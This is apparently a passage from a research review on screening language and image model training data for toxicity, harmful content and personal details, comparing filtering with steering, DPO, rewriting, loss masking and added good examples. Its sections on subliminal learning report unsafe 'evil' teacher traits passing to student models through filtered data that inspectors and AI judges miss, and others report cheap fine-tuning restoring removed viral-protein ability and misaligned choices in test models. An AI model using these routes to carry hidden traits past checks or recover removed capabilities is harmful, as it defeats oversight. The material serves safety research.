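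The team measured the overlap with a quantity it called entanglement. If v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, its entanglement is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

The product is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 or −1 for directions along the same line. Three features in a plane can at best lie along lines 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. High entanglement makes a feature hard to change on its own. If "insulting" and "informal" had a product of 0.8, moving the model one unit away from insults would also move it 0.8 units away from informality.

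Li and colleagues first trained a tiny model whose internal space had only four dimensions. Its data consisted of repeating sequences from three artificial sources, with 12 features in total. For N features in M dimensions, the lowest possible value of the largest entanglement is

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

In practice the features averaged about 0.8. When one source supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the team added data from that source. Li and colleagues reasoned that toxicity in a screened dataset is like the rare source.

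They then trained Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and sexist posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice with different random seeds, on 20 to 26 billion tokens. General knowledge barely changed, and MMLU scores stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%.

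The team looked for a clearer concept of toxicity using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It trained one for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The probes had to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. ToxiGen's hateful statements are designed to sound polite and avoid slurs (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*).

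On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none, but the number of highly accurate heads, which are the ones that matter for steering, also grew. Probe accuracy is only indirect evidence about entanglement, because a model could represent toxicity more strongly without separating it any better from informality.

### What happened after steering and post-training

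Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues chose 30 attention heads and shifted the activity of each along a direction associated with non-toxic text, using three strengths of shift. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, fine-tuning on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

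The team used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the models' continuations of 3,000 ToxiGen prompts, from 0 (least toxic) to 100. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much each treatment damaged the model's general ability to predict language.

| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
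| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic, as supporters of screening would expect. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the C4 model given the same treatment. The difference was 1.7 points for fine-tuning, over 11 for DPO and 20 for weak steering.

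Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23. A loss of L corresponds to choosing among e^L equally likely tokens, so the model went from about 14 effective choices per token to 25. Comparing the models at similar losses is fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength. The 4chan model still did much better on ToxiGen in that comparison. It scored 16.3 with weak steering, at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model scored 19.8 even with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88.

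The advantage was much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of incomplete passages chosen because GPT-2, an older model, tended to continue them with toxic text. The 4chan model scored 14.3 on these prompts at a loss of 2.85, and the C4 model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. Li and colleagues had trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, so steering directions taken from those probes would naturally work better on ToxiGen prompts.

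More 4chan text did not always help. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the C4 model's. With DPO, toxicity was lowest at 15%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment and call 25% deliberately exaggerated.

### How far the result reaches

The C4 model had still seen some abusive text. Mendu and colleagues count about 2% of the pages in C4 as toxic, compared with 4% in Common Crawl. Ending the screening of ordinary web pages would therefore change the training data much less than adding 5% or 10% 4chan text, and most of the text it let in would probably be milder. Li and colleagues did not test whether such a small change brings any of the benefit.

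4chan data also contains slang, arguments and forum chat. The team had no model trained with the same amount of harmless forum text, so the benefit might have come from the forum style rather than the toxicity. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) included such a control in a similar experiment, reported in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Training on the non-toxic sentences from toxic Reddit documents did not improve a model's ability to recognise toxicity. This makes style a less likely explanation for the better probes, though Wang and colleagues did not test steering.

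The toxicity results also depend on one small model, scored only by Perspective API. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with toxic language at a larger scale. The closest study is by Tice and colleagues, who examined AI misbehaviour rather than insults, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model on unfiltered text plus invented documents about misbehaving AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered text alone. After identical post-training, it chose the misaligned action less often than the other model.

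Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described. However, they trained only one model per condition, and the reversal depended on when they added the documents. Models given the documents only late in base training could remain more misaligned after post-training.

Timing also mattered in an experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They gave copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model different final batches of 500 million tokens. One batch contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts, and another contained ordinary web text. After the same fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. A round of DPO on general preference data then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the copy given web text, but by only 24.0 points in the copy given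 harmful scenarios and critiques.

A batch of general writing about how AI should behave gave little or no such protection, which suggests that concrete harmful examples mattered. The examples also had to come last, and the protection almost disappeared when the batch was tiny compared with the earlier training. Lu and colleagues measured refusals, which are not direct evidence of how often a model produces insults.

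The part of a system that learns from abusive material can be separate from the generator. Surana and colleagues replicated an earlier method that uses two small helper models, one fine-tuned on toxic comments and the other on harmless ones. At each step, the method lowers the probability of tokens to which the toxic helper assigns a higher probability than the harmless one does. With GPT-2 as the generator, no continuation in their RealToxicityPrompts sample reached the threshold for toxicity, and 98.5% of continuations stayed below it on ToxiGen. Each continuation took two seconds to generate instead of 0.2. GPT-2's makers had not filtered its training data for toxicity, so these results do not show whether the method would work as well on a model trained on screened data.

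Steering and helper models protect users only while they are running. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out, and the model trained on 4chan text would then be more toxic than the one trained without it. DPO changes the model's weights, so its smaller benefit is the more relevant figure for open-weight models.

### Rewriting and labelling

*Safety Pretraining* combines several forms of guidance. Its researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They had a language model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 in an educational style. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lessons.

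They tested models with 1.7 billion parameters by counting how often they complied with harmful requests. After instruction tuning that included refusals, all the models complied with almost none. The team then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and counted again:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
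| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

The researchers attribute the rise to 43.8% to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. It could also reflect the loss of whole topics, and distinguishing the two explanations would require a matched removal. The later improvements show that teaching a model how to respond to harmful material during pretraining can work better than deleting the material. They do not show that a model needs to see raw abuse, because the added text consisted of explanations and refusals. The test measured compliance, not toxic language.

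Rewriting can lose or change facts. In the project's own example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, is rewritten as a conversation between a child and a parent. The conversation's opening omits the place and date and adds a detail the original page does not mention, that the victims were hanging from trees.

The project also tried labelling, which keeps the original words. The researchers inserted a warning marker at random positions in unsafe passages, so that the model learned to associate the marker with unsafe text. When the model writes, the software compares several possible continuations and discards the half with the highest predicted probability of leading to the marker. Adding this method reduced compliance to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning.

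Simpler labels reduced toxicity less in the experiments by Li and colleagues. They tested two earlier schemes, which label each training text with either a toxicity score or a sentence saying whether it is toxic. At test time, they prompted the model for non-toxic text. The schemes roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen, to 22.0 and 19.0, but on RealToxicityPrompts they reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

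A narrower kind of rewriting changes only the toxic words and tries to preserve the meaning. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had one language model rewrite hateful statements while a small model trained on hate speech helped identify toxic tokens. Where the small model strongly favoured a token, the software made the rewriting model less likely to use it. The team generated several versions of each statement and kept the one with the highest value of

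λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

where t is the toxicity score, s is the similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets the balance between them.

The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on the rewritten text. For GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 42% to 18%. This is weak evidence about screening, because the models had already learned from the original web text. Detoxify, the classifier that helped choose the rewrites, also judged the models trained on them, so part of the improvement may come from toxic text that it fails to detect.

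Automatic judges may also fail to reflect readers' preferences between rewrites. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) used 60 statements to compare editing marked toxic phrases with rewriting the whole sentence more freely. People's preference depended strongly on whether the statements came from a hand-picked set or an existing hate-speech dataset. Two language models used as judges preferred the freer rewrites overall, and their preference did not vary with the source in this way.

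Nobody seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment with posts rewritten to remove the insults, which would show whether the insults themselves help or only the rest of the text. Such posts already exist. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using a Google language model to detoxify 100,000 pairs of messages from the same 4chan collection while trying to keep the useful information.

Some evidence suggests that real abuse is hard to replace in training data. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compared models trained to clean up toxic sentences using either human-annotated or machine-generated examples. The models trained on machine-generated examples did worse, apparently because those examples repeated a few insults, whereas the human data contained 390 different ones. A developer may therefore need to keep real abuse for training moderation tools, even if it is excluded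 from the generator's training data.

### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues kept toxic documents intact but changed what the model learned from them. They used a classifier to mark the risky tokens, then applied the loss masking that Rathi and Radford used on medical text. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove knowledge, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted to preserve understanding. In the sentence "He called her an idiot, so the moderators banned him", the model does not learn to produce "idiot", but it still reads the word, and understanding it helps predict "banned".

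For a document with tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, the model minimises

−Σ [(1 − r_i) log p(x_i) + r_i f(x_i)]

where p(x_i) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones, and r_i is 1 for a risky token and 0 for any other. In the masked version, f is zero, so risky tokens contribute nothing. In a harsher version, f is log(1 − p(x_i)), which penalises the model for making a risky token likely.

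The team applied both versions to Olmo-1B near the end of its pretraining. They replaced about 5% of the last four billion tokens with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They ran each experiment three times and measured recognition with probes on a separate collection of online comments.

Ordinary training on the toxic documents made the model better at recognising toxicity but also made its output considerably more toxic. Both selective methods improved recognition more than ordinary training did, with little increase in toxic output. This advantage remained after instruction tuning. The harsher method left the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text than the masked method did, probably because it discouraged the forum's general style as well as the insults.

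This approach is the most direct answer to the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found, because it improves the model's recognition of abuse without teaching it to produce much more. It still depends on how many insults the classifier catches. The experiment also covered only the last stage of pretraining, and the model's earlier data had already been filtered for toxicity.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on names by fine-tuning models on facts about invented authors. After ordinary training, the model used an author's name in 34.3% of its answers. Masking the names reduced this to 4.1%, but fully correct answers also fell from 28.2% to 20.8%.

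*IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output, rather than using a classifier to judge whether the token looks toxic, and suppresses the influence of the worst tokens during training. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models, and by up to three times compared with methods such as DPO. The result supports acting on the training data instead of waiting for post-training, but the method does not require deleting whole documents.

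### Adding good examples

A developer can also keep the harmful text in the training data and add examples of the behaviour it wants. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding invented stories about well-behaved AI systems worked much better than filtering. Many of these stories describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. Filtered text alone would contain few such examples.

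The team wrote the stories to match situations in its first set of test questions, so the improvement there might come from training on similar situations. On a second set, for which it wrote no stories, misaligned choices still fell from 40% to 6%. The effect also lasted through post-training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Its average score on tests of general ability was about four points lower. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this without restarting training.

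These stories were about AI systems, and the experiment did not test whether examples of civil replies would reduce insults in the same way. The model trained with both filtering and the good examples did about as well as the one trained with the good examples alone.

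## The view that screening alone leaves other routes open

Filtering, rewriting and adding examples change a developer's own training data. A generator's output also depends on what it infers from harmless data, on parts and data that come from other models, and on what people do with it after release. Researchers who stress these routes see screening as one partial layer of protection and expect some unwanted output to remain possible however well a developer screens.

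Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make the most general case in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Their subject is machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something. The most thorough method is to delete the unwanted data and train a new model from scratch, so their argument also applies to screening. They argue that removing data from the training set and keeping certain content out of the output are separate goals, though people often confuse them. Achieving the first does not guarantee the second, because generators can produce things that their training data did not contain.

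One of their examples is Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might stop the model from generating him, but it would also lose the ability to generate many other things. Similarly, the image model CommonCanvas could generate pictures of Mickey Mouse even though its training data showed him only in personal photographs.

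Another of their examples is less convincing. They point out that a model could output a phone number even after its developer had deleted every page containing it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. But a model guessing seven digits at random has a one in ten million chance of producing a particular number, and its output would not show whose number it was.

A model trained on screened data can still produce unwanted output by six routes. The filter may miss some items, or the model may combine harmless items or infer something from patterns in the remaining data. The fourth route is through components or synthetic data from other models. After the initial training, someone can also train the model further or supply the missing material in a prompt.

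### Items the filter missed

Take a hypothetical dataset of a billion images, 2% of which show something the developer wants to remove. Suppose the developer uses a detector with a recall of 94%, the best result among the more than 20 that Creţu and colleagues tested. It would find 18.8 million of the 20 million unwanted images and leave 1.2 million in the training data. If it flagged nothing harmless, the unsafe share would fall from 2% to

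1.2 / (1,000 − 18.8) ≈ 0.12%

That is a large reduction in the share, but 1.2 million images is still a lot to learn from. To leave only 1,000, the detector would need a recall of 99.995%.

The number of images a model needs to learn a concept varies by concept. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines an "imitation threshold" as the smallest number of training images from which a model can produce a recognisable version of something, such as a celebrity's face or Van Gogh's style. Because training many models on different numbers of images would cost too much, the researchers estimated the threshold by counting how often each concept appears in the training data and scoring how well the model imitates it. A threshold for one face is a poor guide to violence, which includes many kinds of scene. The threshold still gives developers a better target than recall alone, because the number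 of images left after screening matters as well as the percentage found.

Text models can also learn from small fragments of their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's training documents were in English, with an occasional French phrase inside an English sentence, but users could still get some basic French out of the model. A filter for French that classifies whole documents would have kept nearly all of those pages.

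Better filters narrow this route, and filters for some material could improve a lot. HarmFormer, the web-text classifier, has 44% recall on hate and violence, so it would leave more than half of such pages in the training data.

### What harmless data can teach

Better filters do much less to prevent composition, because the material that the model combines is harmless. A developer can prevent a combination by removing one of its elements completely, but this may also prevent many harmless outputs. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier image model whose developers removed pictures of people from its training data. Afterwards, they could not get it to draw people, even in harmless scenes.

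Creţu and colleagues screened out images of children, then tested whether the model could still produce a child wearing glasses, which they used as a harmless stand-in. They concluded that screening gave limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. It also made the model worse at depicting related harmless concepts, such as playgrounds. Some images of children had survived the filter, so the result may be explained by those images as well as by the model's ability to combine concepts it had learned separately.

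A model can also infer a fact that nobody stated, which is different from combining things into something new. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the distances between well-known cities and a place labelled only "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance revealed the answer. Afterwards the model could identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country and local food.

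The model seems to have worked this out during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The more capable GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, so models may get better at this kind of inference as they improve.

The conditions were favourable, though. The model saw about 5,000 distances for each hidden place, all in a similar form, and already knew a great deal about Paris. If a developer masks a person's address, the web might contain only a few scattered hints about it, and the model would know nothing else about the house. Treutlein and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated patterns, and left open whether it matters in practice.

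Stereotypes fit those conditions better, because the evidence for them can be spread across thousands of ordinary sentences. Models also pick up patterns in their own behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which a model fine-tuned to act in a certain way could describe that behaviour, although its training examples only showed it and never described it.

### Parts and data from other models

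Developers who screen their own data often rely on models, such as a ready-made text encoder in an image generator, that someone else trained on unscreened data. Developers of text models also increasingly train on examples written by other models. This synthetic data looks easy to screen because the developer can discard anything suspicious and generate more.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that screening training data may not be enough, because a model can pick up another model's preference from data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a second model,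 the student, on the remaining answers without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

The strict filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and each student model then trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*). Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

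This probably happens because a model uses the same weights to predict every kind of text. An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probabilities of some numbers as well as of the word "owl". When the student learns to copy those numbers, its weights change in a way that also favours owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares this to activation steering, which Li and colleagues used to make their 4chan model less toxic. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Traits that could not steer a model directly did not pass through the numbers either.

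Unsafe behaviour can pass from a teacher model to a student model in a similar way to a harmless preference for owls. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to be evil, had it write examples unrelated to that trait and filtered out explicit signs of it. They then tested students on 300 prompts. Three AI judges marked 2.0% of answers unsafe for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. The rate was 10.7% after training on 10,000 examples from the evil teacher, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. Five human annotators gave similar figures.

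In the team's experiments on harmless traits, repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect as adding new ones. A developer who checks synthetic data by training on a small sample could therefore miss a trait that the full dataset would produce.

The effect can also reach images through the text encoder. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image, which is itself a language model, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. With the prompt "My favorite cute creature.", the share of cat pictures rose by 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 14.6). Preferences for colours and art styles hardly affected the pictures.

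The teachers mainly passed on the topic to their students. Students of a teacher biased against cats also produced more cat pictures, though the increase was smaller. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an encoder can introduce unwanted subjects than that it can introduce prejudice against them.

### When hidden traits fail to pass

Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* finds that a trait's direction in one model helps predict that model's own text but is less reliable for another model's text, which may explain the pattern. Transfer between different models does occur, though Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found only a weak effect with numbers in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

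Earlier researchers had reported stronger transfer of a trait between models when the teacher model wrote ordinary answers and an AI judge removed any that hinted at the trait. Follow-up work found that the judge had missed subtle traces of the trait, which people could often spot by reading the answers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports transfer that is harder to explain this way, because it occurred through faithful paraphrases in which a keyword analysis found no sign of the trait.

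The fine-tuning method also matters. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change the model. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA.

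Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every rank, the peak disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student model with a rank-1 add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could still pass on the trait, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 add-on. A developer should therefore not assume that full fine-tuning gives complete protection.

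Changing the prompt can also hide a trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model, with its standard opening instruction in place, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At the most effective rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 12.9% without it. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

A model may still have a trait that its answers don't show. Vo and colleagues trained three chains of ten student models, each on numbers generated by the model before it. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth students in 21.1%. Without the standard instruction, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still pointed towards owls. Two of the three chains began with teachers chosen because an unusually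 large share of their output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

A biased model can influence a student by selecting its training data, even if it writes none of that data. Feng and colleagues also studied a method in which the teacher scores pairs of answers from an existing dataset. A pair scores highly if an instruction such as "You love owls" makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more strongly, and the student trains on the highest-scoring pairs. Developers often use a model to screen training data, which is also a form of selection. However, ordinary screening does not deliberately select for a bias, so any effect would probably be weaker.

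*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the related concern that, if a trait affects which examples pass a filter, an inspector could approve every remaining example and still miss a pattern in the whole collection. The evidence for this is slight, and traits also transferred when the filter kept most of the data.

All these experiments fine-tuned an existing model, which is their most important limit for developers who screen pretraining data. A base model that starts from random weights does not share a starting point with the model that wrote its synthetic data. Subliminal learning is therefore a stronger argument against relying on screened examples in post-training than in pretraining, especially when a company uses one version of a model to train the next.

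### Further training

Anyone with a model's weights can train it on the kind of data its developer removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured what this requires for protein language models, which learn to predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence much as a text model predicts words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

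Screening mainly weakened the models' predictions for viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. One test compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements, scoring perfect agreement as 1 and no agreement as 0. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without screening but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. The effect varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, the retrovirus family accounted for about three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences.

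Fine-tuning on viral proteins, which the filter had removed, then restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. By the same calculation, it would cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and $1 for one with 150 million. Fine-tuning the largest screened model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, also closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins. However, the unscreened model improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

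These results seem to contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered text models still lagged behind after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Part of the difference is what each team counted as durable. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with weaker post-training safeguards, whereas Maiwald and colleagues asked whether an outsider could afford to undo it. They estimated that the computation would cost less than $100 in either case.

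The length of training probably also matters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens. Judging from the compute that Maiwald and colleagues report, their largest model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover fully, so it too would have fallen short at 305 million. The text models might have caught up if training had continued.

Protein data is also easier to get. Most of the relevant sequences are public, and Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing them out of their estimate. They note that leaving it out might not be reasonable for other kinds of data, and good text on dangerous biology is likely to cost far more than the computation.

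It is unclear whether filtered capabilities will be harder to restore in larger models. The cost rose with size for protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered text models did not need more medical text as they grew, and needed slightly less at a billion parameters than at 113 million. A larger model does more computation per token, so the total cost still grows, but from a very low base.

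Further training can also bring back unwanted output, even when the new data contains none of the removed material. Friedrich and colleagues found that image models produced unsafe output more often after fine-tuning on harmless pictures. Later training can also make a text model reveal personal details that it had memorised but seldom produced.

### Material supplied by the user

A text model trained on filtered data can still use a document that someone pastes into the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with biology abstracts. Image generators that accept pictures have the same weakness, because a user can supply a person's likeness that was not in the training data.

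A model may also infer a sensitive fact that the user hasn't supplied. Bogen and colleagues describe a model trained on data about many people similar to a given person, but not on data about that person. A user who enters the person's address and demographic details might get a correct guess about their health. Removing the person's own records cannot prevent this, because the model learned the pattern from other people's records.

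They also point out that harmless output can serve a harmful purpose. A picture of a street covered in red paint might suit a film poster, but someone could also publish it as evidence of a massacre. No change to the training data could prevent the second use and still allow the first, because the picture is the same in both.

A company that runs its own model can check prompts and outputs, and an output filter can catch a violent picture however the model came to produce it. But as Bogen and colleagues note, software that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him, so the knowledge of what to block remains somewhere in the system. The best reason to use both screening and filters is that people who download an open-weight model can leave out the filter but cannot switch off the effects of screening with a setting.

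### What a higher cost is worth

Supporters of screening accept that it can fail. O'Brien and colleagues call data filtering and circuit breaking "useful – but not unbreakable". But Stephen Casper, one of those colleagues, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that removing the knowledge left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The protein results make this stronger claim hard to defend as a general rule.

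The more modest reply is that making misuse harder has value even if it doesn't prevent it. Suppose 10,000 people would ask a model for something harmful, but only 100 of them have the skill and patience to retrain it. Screening that forced them to retrain it would stop the other 9,900, even if the computation cost only $80. People would also come across such output by accident less often.

This reply is weaker for open-weight models, because one of the 100 could publish the retrained version for everyone else to use. That matters more if the model was retrained to depict gore, since it would serve anyone who wants gore, than if it was retrained to give one woman's address, which helps only people who are looking for her.

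Screening can also make other controls more useful. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the medium-sized model they examined mostly failed to learn about those families from the others. Restricting access to the removed data would make the missing ability harder to restore. Restricting access would not help with violent pictures, because film stills and news photographs are widely available.

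Evidence on names, violent scenes and biased terms can settle three disputes. The dispute over names is whether deleting the passages that contain a personal detail stops a model from producing it, or whether missed copies and later training bring it back. Violent scenes can show how much it matters that models can combine elements from different pictures, because a model trained without any flagged pictures has few other ways to depict violence. The dispute over bias is whether developers should remove prejudiced text at all, or keep it and change the balance of the other training data.

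## Personal names: does removing them stop a model from producing them?

Deleting a passage about someone can keep their details out of a model's output only if the model would have learned them from that passage. In that case, the experiments suggest deletion usually works. But detectors miss many personal details, and removing one person's details can make a model more likely to output someone else's. Researchers also disagree about how often the real details in a model's output are memorised.

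### Memorised, guessed, invented or supplied

Suppose a chatbot writes the name Maria Rossi next to an email address that a real Maria Rossi uses. There are four possible explanations, and the output looks the same under each. The model may have memorised the pair from a web page. It may have built the address from the first name and surname, as many organisations do. It may have invented a story character whose details happen to match a real person's. Or the user may have typed the address earlier in the conversation.

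Deleting the web page prevents only the first. The model could still guess the address, because it learns the usual formats from other people's addresses, and a developer would have to remove nearly all of those to prevent such guesses. Screening can't prevent coincidences unless the model stops inventing names altogether. It also doesn't stop a model from repeating what the user has typed.

*SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), adds that a model can also infer a detail from other facts, such as where a student studies from where their professor works. It describes checking for memorisation by training a second model on the same data without the person's record. If the second model cannot produce the detail, the first had probably memorised it. Screening makes the same change to the data, so this test also measures how much screening would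 help.

Some details, such as social security numbers, are so hard to guess that a correct one is good evidence of memorisation by itself. A name is weak evidence because thousands of people may share it. A count of the names in a model's output would mostly include celebrities and fictional characters, so most researchers count email addresses or phone numbers instead.

Even researchers who study names have trouble deciding which ones count as leaks. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on private text and ignored every name that the original model could already produce. They give the example of an Ohio resident called Jim Carrey who is convicted of embezzlement. Their method would miss that leak because the original model could already produce the actor's name.

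### Why not remove every name?

A model trained without any names could not identify who wrote *Hamlet* or who governed France in 1960. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues note that answering factual questions depends on memorised facts, and many of those facts are about people.

Lukas and colleagues measured how much removing personal details from training text worsens a model's predictions. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without 21 kinds of detail, including names, organisations and phone numbers. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among, was 9 for the ordinary model and 16 for the one trained on scrubbed text. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. Masking these details only in the ordinary model's output raised its perplexity to 14. Most of the increase therefore came from being unable to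 state the details, and the rest from learning less about the remaining text.

Developers usually aim to remove only the details of private people. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that OpenAI released for this purpose. The detector looks for eight kinds of detail, including private people's names, addresses and dates of birth, and is meant to ignore public figures. Private people and public figures can be hard to tell apart, as with a crime victim named in the news.

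### What detectors miss

A scrubber first has to find the personal details. Simple pattern-matching rules can find email addresses and phone numbers because these have recognisable formats. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran such rules over the Pile, the text collection that Longpre and colleagues filtered for toxicity. From a hand-checked sample, they estimated that the rules found 12.6 million genuine email addresses. But only about 22% of the strings flagged as ordinary US phone numbers were genuine. A typical false alarm is 2147483647, which begins with the Dallas area code but is a number that programmers often use as a maximum value.

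Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes a trained model that uses the surrounding words. Subramani and colleagues consider such models too slow to run on a whole pretraining corpus. Privacy Filter reduces this problem because it is small enough to run on a laptop, and de Bourcy and colleagues list preparing training data among its uses.

The results of Lukas and colleagues show what scrubbing can achieve and how easily a test can flatter it. They used two taggers, which are models that label names and similar details, and replaced everything the taggers found with a mask. They then attacked the fine-tuned models in three ways. The figures are for GPT-2 Large, trained on the court cases:

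| Attack | Unscrubbed text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training details found by generating text freely | 23% | 0% |
| Correct detail restored to a masked sentence | 18% | 0% |
| Correct detail picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |

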